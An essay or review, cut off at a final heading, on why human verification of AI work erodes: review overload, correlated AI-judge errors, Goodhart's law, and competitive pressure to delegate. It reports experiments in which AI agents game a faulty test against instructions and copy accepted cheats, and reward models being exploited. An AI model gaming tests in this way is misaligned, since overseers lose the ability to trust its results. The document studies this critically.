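Someone who skims an AI's work may be sensibly weighing the effort of checking against the consequences of an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 book-length guide, describes a study in which participants checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

When people checking a paper are short of time, they look for signs of quality instead of following the argument. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) argues that this fails with AI-written papers, because AI makes text plausible with very little effort, and readers can tell whether it is reliable only by following the argument, which takes longer.

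Besides fluent style and passing tests, Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own.

Naito collects signs that something similar is happening in institutions. About one in twenty papers accepted at two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented and that reviewers had let through. By one estimate, AI wrote 21% of the reviews for another conference, ICLR 2026, in full. The clearest evidence on time pressure comes from patent offices and doesn't involve AI. When examiners get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

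*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for how the volume of work affects the share that gets checked. Suppose machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest. The checked share is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the volume doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40%.

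Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the load keeps compounding. Naito calculates that if the load grows 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate would nearly double the time left before overload. The preprint server arXiv took this approach in 2026 by limiting each person to two submissions a month. Naito's argument applies to institutions that anyone can flood with submissions, such as courts and patent offices. A hospital controls how many patients it takes, so it can keep the load within what its physicians can review.

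Reviewers may also cut their hours when reviewing seems less worthwhile. In the peer-review model of *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), sufficiently advanced writing technology reduces what an editor learns from each hour of review. Reviewers then offer fewer hours, which increases the loss. If a 1% cut in review time lowers the value of verified knowledge by 1%, and reviewing costs rise in a standard way, this withdrawal doubles the original loss. The loop gain is then 0.5, so the process settles at a lower level. With full information, better technology instead increases both reviewing and verified knowledge.

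### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the comparison to the whole economy. In their model, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power. The cost to verify it is an expert's wage times the delay before the outcome is visible, divided by the expert's experience. Firms automate a task if automation costs less than the human wage, and they can afford to verify it if verification costs less than their budget for it.

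Suppose AI can do 80% of tasks cheaply enough, people can afford to verify 50%, and the two are unrelated. The tasks then fall into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone (40%) | Runaway risk zone (40%) |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone (10%) | Pure tacit zone (10%) |

Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two shares, here 30 percentage points, the measurability gap. The gap understates the problem in this example, since 40% of tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. These tasks are in the "runaway risk" zone because of what they cost to automate and verify, and the name doesn't mean that the process feeds itself.

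Some of the conclusions follow from the model's equations. As computing power grows, the share of tasks that AI can do approaches 100%, because the model sets no minimum cost of automation. Experience settles at the amount of practice divided by the rate of forgetting. If people get 0.4 units of practice from work and 0.1 from simulations, and the forgetting rate is 0.5, experience settles at 1. If automation cuts practice at work to 0.1, experience falls to 0.4 and verification costs 2.5 times as much. Adding 0.3 units of simulated practice would prevent this.

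They also conclude that the economy is heading for one of two states. In the "hollow economy," output soars while people lose control of it, and in the "augmented economy," verification keeps up with AI. They only sketch this part and leave the full mathematics to a later version. In the core equations, more computing power reduces practice, which reduces experience and makes verification more expensive, but these changes don't then lead people to delegate more. With fixed inputs, the core model has only one long-run state, so it has no tipping point. It supports the prediction that the verified share will decline steadily if computing power keeps growing and nobody responds.

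The paper also suggests that a firm liable for damage would spend more on verification when it deploys more AI, or when the AI's behavior moves further from what people want. This would correct the problem at least in part. Without liability, spending on verification falls to a minimum. If the hospital in the first example had to pay for only $3,000 of the $10,000 in harm, it would start checking at an error rate of 1.7% instead of 0.5%.

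### AI that checks AI

An AI reviewer could make checking far cheaper. If the reviewer costs $1 per order and catches 80% of mistakes, it pays for itself above an error rate of 0.0125%. But AI reviewers tend to miss the mistakes that AI systems make. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of mistakes and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If they always miss the same mistakes, the second reviewer catches nothing new. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code comes close to this second case when the reviewer has no independent description of what the code should do, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

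Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would provide less information than five independent ones. A second reviewer would still help. If two reviewers each miss 20% of mistakes and their errors have the same correlation, about 7% of mistakes would get past both, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

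*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. In tests with medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even in a fresh session that hid its origin. Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of specialized decision models were correlated with those of language models.

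Catalini and colleagues assume that using AI to check AI work makes an economy's AI systems drift further from what people want. The evidence supports their premise that AI systems' errors overlap, but it doesn't show that the harm outweighs the benefit of catching errors. The balance depends on whether people take agreement between AI systems as proof and stop checking the work themselves.

AI reviewers can also be wrong about how much checking is worthwhile. Lijo had an AI model check briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the model was given the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. The experiment tested only one model, which was given explicit costs, but it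 suggests that automatic checking still depends on somebody knowing the real error rate. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring judges' shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, and someone has to understand the work well enough to supply those examples.

### Work that machines can check and people who can check it

Checks that don't rely on an AI's judgment avoid much of this problem. For example, a computer can verify a formal proof even if it looks strange to a mathematician. In the formula from *Execution and Evaluation*, the checked share stays at 100% at any volume if machines can do all the checking.

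Most automatic checks are less complete. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews programs that compare an AI's answer with a reference answer. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of notation or formatting. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. People then have to sort through the rejected work or discard good answers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) adds that automatic checking reduces but doesn't eliminate human effort on new kinds of work, because people still have to specify what they want. A test that captures only part of what they want is a proxy, and AI may learn to pass it without serving its purpose.

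Having to check AI work can also raise demand for expertise. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, model a firm in which junior workers pass difficult problems to senior experts. The AI makes convincing mistakes, which people can spot only in areas they know. If the AI takes over the juniors' routine tasks, the firm hires fewer juniors but wants each to know more, so that they can catch errors without constantly asking the experts. Demand for senior experts holds steady or rises at first, and falls only once the AI is much better.

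The result reverses if the AI extends what juniors can do or helps the experts directly, because the firm can then hire people who know less. Where firms want more knowledgeable juniors, higher pay for knowledge could counteract the loss of understanding, but there would be fewer such jobs.

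## How far a measured target can drift from its purpose

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. His remark, which was about monetary policy, became known as Goodhart's law. Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

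Taken literally, the law is too strong. If a score overstates every treatment plan by the same amount, it still ranks the plans correctly, and choosing the plan with the highest score does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to show that the harm depends on how a proxy's errors relate to the behavior that optimization favors. In a harmful case the paper describes, a change to a model's prompt raised the score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

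The damage can level off or keep growing, depending on how far the neglected parts of the goal can fall and how large the proxy's errors can get.

### Draining what the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that improves only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources.

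Suppose the hospital cares about how fast it treats patients (x) and how well it looks after them once they are home (y). The value of its work is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited staff time means that 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. Neth uses the same numbers for happiness and beauty. The highest total the hospital can reach is 6.64, with 3.32 on each. It starts at 3 on each, with some staff time to spare, and tells an AI system to maximize speed.

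| | Speed | Follow-up care | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After using the spare time | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| After moving some staff from follow-up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| After moving more | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| End | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Speed improves at every step. The total also improves at first, so early results would support the policy. By the end, the hospital gives up one point of follow-up care to gain 0.08 points of speed.

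The damage stops there only because follow-up care can't fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, say because neglected patients stopped trusting doctors and stayed away when ill, speed would rise only to 4.32, its maximum, and the total would be −5.7. Each further point lost from follow-up would then lower the total by a full point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles at the proxy's maximum, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. The result requires that increasing any attribute always uses resources, and that increasing any attribute the proxy includes always raises the proxy's value. For the loss to become arbitrarily large, two more conditions must hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the available resources or make the world worse than any given standard, a condition that Neth calls Compactness. At least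 one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

Neth considers Compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that people end up worse off than they began. The hospital example satisfies it, but if the hospital starts at 2 on each attribute, maximizing speed raises the total from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

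Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if completely losing some attribute the target omits would make things worse than they are now, whatever happened to everything else. A hospital that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, because without follow-up care its total can't exceed 4.25, but one that starts at 2 and 2 does not. Institutions that already do reasonably well on things nobody measures therefore have the most to lose from a crude target, while badly run ones may gain from it. Neth's result describes only where optimization ends, not how long it takes.

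A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online essay about the mathematics of Goodhart's law, objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out improvements that help everything at once. Real hospitals can make such improvements. Better hand washing, for example, shortens stays and prevents infections that might affect patients after they go home. But once a hospital has made the easy improvements, it faces trade-offs like those in the table.

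### Rare but very large errors

Even a proxy that covers everything people care about will contain errors. If people select strongly on the proxy, its largest errors can matter more than its usual accuracy. A distribution has a thin tail if extreme values quickly become very rare, as with human height, and a heavy tail if they stay fairly common, as with wealth.

Suppose the hospital tries out thousands of treatment policies. Their true benefits follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hospital adopts those that score above some cutoff. It could use either of two scores. The first has a moderate error in every measurement, which also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The second is exactly right for 99% of policies, but for the other 1% a recording mistake adds at least one point, and the chance that it adds more than y points is 1/y².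 The policies that pass have these average true benefits:

| Cutoff | Moderate errors everywhere (thin tail) | Rare, sometimes huge errors (heavy tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

The second score is better as long as the hospital isn't too selective. But at a cutoff of 4, 96% of the policies that pass contain a recording mistake. An analyst who checked a hundred policies chosen at random from all of them, not just those that pass, would probably find one mistake or none and conclude that the second score was excellent.

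Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for errors that are independent of the true benefit. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the benefit, increasingly strict selection eventually does no better than choosing at random. If their tail is thin enough and the benefit has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps increasing the benefit without limit. "Catastrophic" in the title means only that all the gains from selection disappear. A commenter on the original essay found the word misleading because ending up where one started isn't very bad. One of the essay's writers replied that for a very powerful AI system, a random outcome might itself be a catastrophe.

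El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how strictly to select on a proxy when the goal has an upper limit and the proxy's error has a heavy tail. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough because the derivation assumes that the proxy is nearly perfect. They also depend on the goal's distribution. In one of their calculations, where the goal had a heavy tail too, harm began only at about the top one in four million.

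Selection can also do unlimited harm if the worst options have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average error is zero at every level of the goal, but ever stricter selection makes the expected outcome infinitely bad. Something similar could happen at the hospital if the most dangerous discharge policies also distorted the records most, for example because patients who died at home never counted as readmitted.

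AI developers face this problem when they train an AI system with a reward model, a second system that predicts which answers people prefer. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models and found that the scores looked thin-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But Gao and colleagues had shown in 2023 that training against a reward model first improves answers and can then make them worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the errors depend on answer quality, so answers that the reward model overrates also tend to be bad.

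Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between a goal and its proxy's error. If the two together follow a bell-shaped distribution and the goal varies more than the error, raising the proxy still raises the goal. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors mostly accompany low values of the goal, so the goal falls toward its minimum as the proxy rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. Doubling the proxy cutoff cuts the expected goal to a quarter for one tail and to a sixteenth for a thinner one. To judge a proxy, people therefore need to know which outcomes its errors tend to accompany, as well as how large the errors are.

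A system can also create errors by changing the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimated how strongly its content would shape users' tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the true benefit to users. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on true benefit, while the highest true benefit of any version was 56,539.

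### Animals, institutions and machines

Neth takes the term "proxy failure" from a 2024 article by John and colleagues, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argue that a single mechanism operates in biology, institutions and machine learning. Whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, they say, the resulting pressure tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal.

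A measured target can drift from its purpose without anyone intending it. When officials in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, some residents deliberately exploited it by cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Evolution can produce a similar drift without any planning. If peahens choose mates by their tails, males that put more into growing their tails leave more offspring, even if they are no healthier. Addictive drugs also set off dopamine signals that normally accompany useful rewards such as food.

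John and colleagues stress that the failure is often only partial. A peacock whose tail is too long gets eaten, which limits how exaggerated the signal can become. Selection between whole systems can also help, since a company that rewards its staff by misleading measures may lose customers to one that measures better. So can using several competing proxies, because hospital managers who have to answer for speed, complaints and survival will find it harder to neglect one of them unnoticed.

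These forces also have limits. If every hospital in a region buys the same AI system, patients have no better hospital to go to. Selection also favors whatever helps an institution survive, which may not be what people want from it. Neth points out that even a large set of proxies can leave out something that matters.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

When workers copy whatever scored well, a rare error can become common. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. Passing the tests was the proxy for correct code, and an agent counted as cheating if it wrote code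 just to satisfy the faulty test.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and labeled it accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. The increase seems to come mainly from a sentence in the instructions about how code gets accepted, because only 4 of 68 agents cheated without it. Once agents could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

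Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the code still cheated. The record still contained a method that passed the test, even when it was labeled as rejected. Honest teammates could help if they spoke up before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

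Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This is good evidence that one accepted cheat leads to more, but it doesn't show a runaway process. The networks ran for only a few rounds per problem, and when they moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating did carry over within a single conversation, where 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they hadn't. The effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

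Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About four fifths of the agents used the same OpenAI model, and models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model copies cheats more may depend on the setting.

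Copying of this kind would make the hospital's second score much worse. If staff imitated the policies with the best scores and the share of policies with recording mistakes rose from 1% to 10%, the average benefit at a cutoff of 3 would drop from 1.9 to 1.0.

### Revising the proxy or keeping it fixed

The hospital could review its target regularly instead of pursuing speed indefinitely. Suppose it starts from the best balance, 3.32 on each attribute, and at each review targets whichever attribute then adds more value for the staff time it takes. If it reviews the target after every gain of 0.5 points on the targeted attribute, the total never falls below about 6.4. If it waits for a gain of 0.9 points, the total can drop to 4.6 before the next review, which is hardly better than the 4.25 it would reach with a fixed target.

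Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising a machine's target can guarantee improvement, as long as some attributes matter more than others at the margin. The machine must also change the world slowly relative to how often people review its target, must not waste resources, and must not stop people from changing the target. Neth replies that this is too much to expect of people, who would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one currently matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

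He suggests a more modest approach, "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best proxy available, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. They then only need to know whether things are improving overall. Even that can be hard to tell if the effects take years to appear, or if something unrelated, such as an epidemic, makes results worse.

A less capable optimizer does less damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximizes a proxy based on too little information about what people want. But a suitable proxy based on the same information can improve on the status quo if people constrain the agent enough.

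Fixed metrics have advantages too. People can compare results across years, and managers can't switch to whichever measure makes them look good. Many institutions adopted metrics because personal judgments were often unfair. A hospital could keep an old measure for comparison and still change which measures it rewards.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), AI developers can slow the divergence between proxy and goal by retraining reward models on new human feedback, but each round brings smaller gains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. It proposes letting the reward model adapt continuously as the model being trained changes, so that no fixed flaw remains to be exploited. This makes revision faster, but people still have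 to judge which answers are good.

The number of those judgments limits how much optimization can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a system that learns what people want from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If p is the share of possible answers that suit a given request, and K measures how far training moves the system from its original behavior, the average gain in quality is at most

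√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

standard deviations. If 1% of answers suit a request, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, however hard developers optimize. A million comparisons raise the limit to only 4.5. Beyond that point, more optimization can't help and may do harm. In experiments, a formula of this shape fit the results closely, though a large AI model stood in for the people whose preferences the system was learning.

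The limit assumes that the comparisons reflect what people want. At the hospital, physicians would supply them by judging pairs of discharge plans, and their judgments could also show when the score is failing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a simple check for this, which is to track the correlation between the proxy and the true reward during training. The correlation stays near 1 while the proxy is sound and falls toward 0 or below as it fails.

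The hospital could do the same with a sample of cases that physicians judge independently. But physicians who no longer know the work well may rely on the dashboard to decide which patients did well. Their judgments would then match the score almost perfectly, so the hospital would see no reason to revise the score.

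## Competitive pressure to delegate

Suppose the hospital's managers do notice that the score has drifted and that their physicians are losing the ability to judge it. They could give every physician time to assess some cases without the AI system. But the other hospitals in the region save that time, and much of the damage from lost understanding falls on somebody else. The managers may therefore let the decline continue even though they can foresee the consequences.

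### A loss that rivals share

Independent case reviews cost a hospital $3 million a year. They also help maintain the region's pool of experienced physicians, who change jobs, advise each other and write up unusual cases. Suppose a hospital that goes without reviews causes $10 million of damage a year, split equally among all the hospitals in the region.

With two hospitals, each bears $5 million of that damage. A hospital that dropped its reviews would save $3 million and lose $5 million, so it keeps them. With five hospitals, each bears $2 million, so a hospital that drops its reviews gains a net $1 million. But the other four can make the same calculation. If all five drop their reviews, each saves $3 million but bears $10 million, a fifth of the combined damage, and ends up $7 million worse off.

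Even a hospital that foresees the losses has a reason to drop its reviews. If the other four have dropped theirs, the fifth loses $8 million by keeping its reviews and $7 million by dropping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each hospital does better by dropping its reviews whatever the others do, yet all five would be better off if they all kept them.

Three hospitals would each bear $3.3 million of the cost and keep their reviews, but if a fourth opens, each hospital's share falls to $2.5 million and all four drop them. Even two hospitals may drop their reviews if doing so also lets one take $4 million of business from the other. The first to drop them gains $7 million in total and bears $5 million of the cost. The other then does the same and wins the business back, which leaves both $7 million worse off than when they kept their reviews.

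Agreements can help, but they tend to stay small. If two of the five hospitals sign a binding contract to keep their reviews, each loses $6 million instead of $7 million. The three outside the contract lose only $3 million each, because they don't pay for reviews. None of them wants to join, because a third member would lose $4 million.

### The same game with layoffs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyze a game of the same form. Each of N identical firms decides what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm an amount s. The displaced worker then spends less, which reduces the whole sector's sales by ℓ, and each firm bears only ℓ/N of that. Each further task is also harder to automate, at a rate k. A firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while (s − ℓ)/k would maximize the firms' combined profit. As long as both shares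 are between 0 and 1, the difference, which they call the over-automation wedge, is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

In one of their examples, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, and each automated task reduces sales by 35% of a wage. With wages and k both set to 1, s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35, and their formulas give these results:

| Number of firms | Tasks each firm automates | Loss of the possible profit gain |
|---|---|---|
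| 1 | 35% | None |
| 2 | 52.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 63% | 64% |
| 20 | 68% | 90% |
| Very many | 70% | All of it |

If every task is equally easy to automate (k = 0), firms automate nothing when N is less than ℓ/s and everything when N is greater. If ℓ is also greater than s, each firm loses ℓ − s per task, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the hospital example, s = 3 and ℓ = 10, so the threshold is about 3.3 and each hospital loses 7 per task.

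*The AI Layoff Trap* models a loss of consumer demand that firms share. It includes neither skill nor proxies, so it can't show that competition erodes understanding or the quality of a measure. Its arithmetic applies to any loss that a firm partly passes on to its rivals, but a loss of understanding may not be split equally among firms. A firm whose staff can no longer repair its systems bears much of the loss itself. Patients also bear harm that no hospital pays for, however few hospitals there are. Because the model covers a single period, it explains why no firm holds back, but not why a loss of understanding would speed up.

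In the model, better AI makes the problem worse. Each firm hopes to take customers from the others by automating, but these gains cancel out when they all automate, as they did for the two hospitals. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, however, automation raises demand, and firms automate too little. Similarly, if some way of using AI improved physicians' understanding, a hospital would share the benefit with its rivals and so would invest too little in it.

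Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, but that layoffs may never be fast enough for it to matter. The sign that it does matter would be profits falling during mass layoffs.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition once gave institutions a reason to look after people, because institutions that neglected the people they needed fell behind. Firms needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. Many states built schools and extended the vote partly to get an educated workforce and a motivated army. Competition also limited harmful customs and ideologies, since communities badly damaged by them tended to lose out to others.

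Once AI can do the work, the same competition pushes people out of it. A firm that insists on close human oversight is slower than a rival that doesn't. Training an employee takes years, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. A government that leaves defense and economic planning to officials may fall behind one that automates this work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that declining to adopt a superior military AI system can even look irresponsible. Ideologies that harm people could also spread among AI systems even after ruining the human communities that held them.

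Kulveit and colleagues consider the rentier state the closest existing case. It funds itself from oil or similar revenue and can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Redistribution might not solve this, because if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state even though it no longer needed them.

People who do an institution's work know how it operates, and they can refuse to do it. A soldier can disobey an order, and a clerk can notice that a new rule makes no sense. When an institution stops employing such people, it loses both their understanding and their objections.

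Competition doesn't necessarily protect the people who remain. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that when AI systems compete for something only people can supply, people get a larger share of the gains. But once AI systems no longer need people's cooperation, its value falls to zero, no matter how many systems compete. Similarly, competition between hospitals would raise the pay of physicians who can check the AI system, but only while hospitals still want that checking done.

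### Who would lose control, and who could prevent it

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, that competition would concentrate power in a few people's hands instead of taking it from everyone. Most people would lose their wages, but the income would go to human owners of capital, who could invest it well if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted. Davidson also thinks a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the states that matter most. These people would have truthful AI advice and strong reasons not to give up control. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single prisoner's dilemma. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI could be an improvement if the AI is well aligned with what people want.

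A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues made a similar point about shareholders, who know little about what their companies do but still collect most of the surplus. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose out, but it depends on auditors, courts and rival investors knowing more than the shareholders do. If those groups also relied on AI systems they couldn't check, a small elite could keep formal control of institutions that nobody understood.

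The pressure also depends on whether human involvement reduces a firm's value once or slows its growth every year. A firm that gives up 10% of its value once, to make its systems understandable, stays 10% behind its rival. If two firms start at the same size and one grows 15% a year instead of 20% because people slow it down, it will be 43% of the other's size after twenty years. A firm may be able to stay competitive after a one-time loss, but this is much harder when the gap widens every year.

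People also disagree about whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon say they are in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race doesn't have the payoffs of one. The two hospitals show how much the payoffs matter. If developers expected to bear enough of the harm from their own systems, each would hold back as long as the others did, and would mainly need reassurance that they would. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes coordination so hard, given that four of the people apparently giving in to the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

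A handful of developers could plausibly reach an agreement, but this is much less plausible for the thousands of firms that use AI, where most of the loss of understanding would happen.

### Would damage to institutions slow AI development?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers, although people who lose work or autonomy usually organize. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Displaced professionals may be better at organizing than earlier workers were. Jedlička also thinks that societies could restrict extremely powerful AI before it arrives, merely because they expect it, and calls such a change a "social singularity."

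The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues describe checks on institutions, including protest and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken them, for example by helping the police predict unrest. But they say little about how people would fight back, and to forecast steady decline they need to explain why resistance would fail. Jedlička's own precedents don't show that resistance would succeed. He notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

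Damage to institutions might itself slow AI development, though he doesn't argue this. By his account, the American AI industry grew out of strong financial institutions, skilled people and knowledge from universities. AI companies also need courts that enforce contracts, reliable electricity and a steady supply of chips. Suppose delegation reinforces itself with a loop gain of 1.1, and institutional damage slows AI enough to subtract 0.2. The gain is then 0.9 and the process settles, but only after multiplying the original change tenfold.

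Institutional damage may well slow AI development at some point, but probably too late to preserve understanding. AI companies could draw on existing capital, power plants and trained staff for years after schools began to fail, and they could replace some scarce employees with AI. Regulators and courts restrain AI companies, so weakening those institutions could speed up development. Slower development also wouldn't restore lost understanding. The hospital's current AI system would keep working, and in Krakauer's model a lost skill returns only if people use the tool much less than they did when they lost it.

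### Evidence that rivalry cuts human review

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes such as the safety-related resignations at OpenAI. Frimpong concludes that ethical review can formally continue while losing its influence. Shorter development cycles leave less time for review, and reviewers may be able to advise against a release but not stop it. The comparison is weak evidence that competition causes this loss of influence, because it includes no company that doesn't face intense competition and Frimpong had to rely largely on public accounts.

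Layoffs offer a different kind of evidence. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. They also mention Devin, an AI programmer that reportedly lets one senior engineer do the work of a five-person team. That engineer would then have to understand what five people used to know. But layoffs don't show how carefully the remaining employees check the work, and executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

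AI agents can also produce more than people can review, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that their activity compounds with the number of agents. Reviewers can therefore develop the approval fatigue described earlier even without competition, though competition makes it harder to slow down. The patent examiners discussed earlier are good evidence that people review less well when they have less time. The evidence that competition causes this lack of time consists mostly of arguments about incentives and case studies.

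### When competition rewards understanding

Competition can also favor firms that understand their work. If a software company's product crashes within days of an update, its customers leave for a company that can find the fault. What separates this case from the five hospitals is who bears the loss, and how soon. A firm has a financial reason to maintain understanding if

its share of the loss × the loss, discounted for delay > what it saves by neglecting understanding

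Suppose managers discount future money by 15% a year. A hospital that bears all $10 million of damage keeps its $3 million reviews if the damage will arrive within about eight and a half years, or within about three and a half years if it bears half. If it bears a fifth, it drops the reviews even when the damage is immediate. A manager who expects to leave in two years may discount later losses far more heavily.

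Buyers who can judge quality can make the loss come sooner. If patients noticed that one of the five hospitals had dropped its reviews and took $2 million of business elsewhere, dropping them would cost the hospital $4 million and save it $3 million. Few patients could notice this. Economists call a service a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Bauer, cited in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026), studies preserved human skill as a signal of competence in such markets. A hospital could, for instance, publish its physicians' scores on independent tests taken without AI.

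### Liability and insurance

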